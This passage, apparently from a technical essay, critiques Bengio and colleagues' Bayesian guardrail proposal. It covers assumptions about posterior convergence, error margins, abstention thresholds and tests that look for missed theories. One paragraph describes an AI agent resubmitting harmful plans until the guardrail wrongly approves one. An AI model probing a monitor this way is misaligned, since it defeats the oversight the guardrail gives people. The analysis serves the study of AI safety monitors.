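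The proof is valid, but almost all of its conclusion is already contained in Assumption 4.13, under which the network converges to P_n on the queries people will put to it. The proposition applies this to confident answers. Anyone who thinks training might overlook an important group of theories has the same reason to doubt the assumption. Bengio and colleagues openly label it as an assumption and leave measuring computational uncertainty to future work.

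The level ρ must also suit the hazard. In the sampling example, the exact risk was 0.9% and the system sometimes reported nearly zero. This counts as a failure at ρ = 0.008 but not at ρ = 0.02, because the exact risk is below 0.02. For a catastrophe that is unacceptable at one in a million, ρ must be below one in a million, and Q must be accurate to within half of that. Full epistemic caution eventually covers every ρ, but the proposition does not specify how much computation each level requires.

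The paper acknowledges that even a very low failure rate leaves some overconfident answers. These may be tolerable if they occur on random queries, but they are more dangerous if an AI agent keeps proposing plans until the guardrail accepts one. If the guardrail has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly approving each harmful plan, an agent that submits 20,000 such plans has an 86% chance of getting at least one approved. The paper's scope excludes both adversarial queries and harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by a lack of data or computation.

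### Margins, abstention and the missing theory

If the designers know how large the error can be, they can allow for it. Suppose a guardrail should block actions whose exact posterior risk is 1% or more, and Q is never off by more than 0.4 percentage points. The guardrail can then approve only actions for which Q is below 0.6%. Bengio and colleagues give a general version of this rule, in which the bound on the error holds with high probability. As the bound grows, the guardrail blocks more harmless actions, and at one percentage point it blocks everything.

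The bound is hard to find. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed using existing methods for estimating a trained predictor's errors. They presented this as a remedy for small errors in the details of a known theory, and did not claim that it would reveal theories the network had missed altogether.

An interval based on the spread among sampled theories may well fail to account for theories the sample missed. If 100 sampled theories all give a harm probability of almost zero, the interval will be very narrow. A better calculation limits how much weight the missed theories could have. If none of 100 independent samples from the exact posterior belongs to a group chosen in advance, such as the theories that predict serious harm, then a 95% upper limit on the group's weight is about 3%.

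That calculation depends on the samples coming from P_n. The faulty network in the three-graph example never produces the arrow from B to A, so drawing more samples makes the estimate more confident without making it more accurate. After 10,000 samples, the same calculation would put the missing graph's weight below about 0.03%, when it is actually 62.5%.

Using the network to estimate its own error has the same weakness. The 2026 paper treats a statement such as "P_n gives this action a harm probability below 0.01" as a definite mathematical claim, which the network can learn to evaluate. It could evaluate such claims correctly with enough computation, but if it has too little, a theory missing from its estimate of harm is likely to be missing also from its estimate of P_n.

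Abstention depends on these error estimates. Bengio and colleagues recommend that the system withhold its answer in safety-critical settings when its uncertainty is large. This should prevent many mistakes on questions where the network's estimated uncertainty is high, but a missing theory can make that estimate too low. The recommendation also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice. According to the 2026 paper, the threshold needs a separate analysis where silence carries its own risks, as it might in an emergency.

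A check from outside the network would be more informative. Developers could compare separately trained networks, since comparing separate chains on corrupted photographs revealed a disagreement that was much less visible on ordinary ones. But networks that use the same search method may all miss the same obscure theory and agree on the wrong answer. Developers could also build problems small enough to solve exactly, in which a hard-to-find theory has 1% of the posterior and predicts harm with high probability, and count how often the network's answer reflects that theory. Failure would be strong evidence against relying on the network as a guardrail. Success would be encouraging, but theories can be much harder to find in a larger space.
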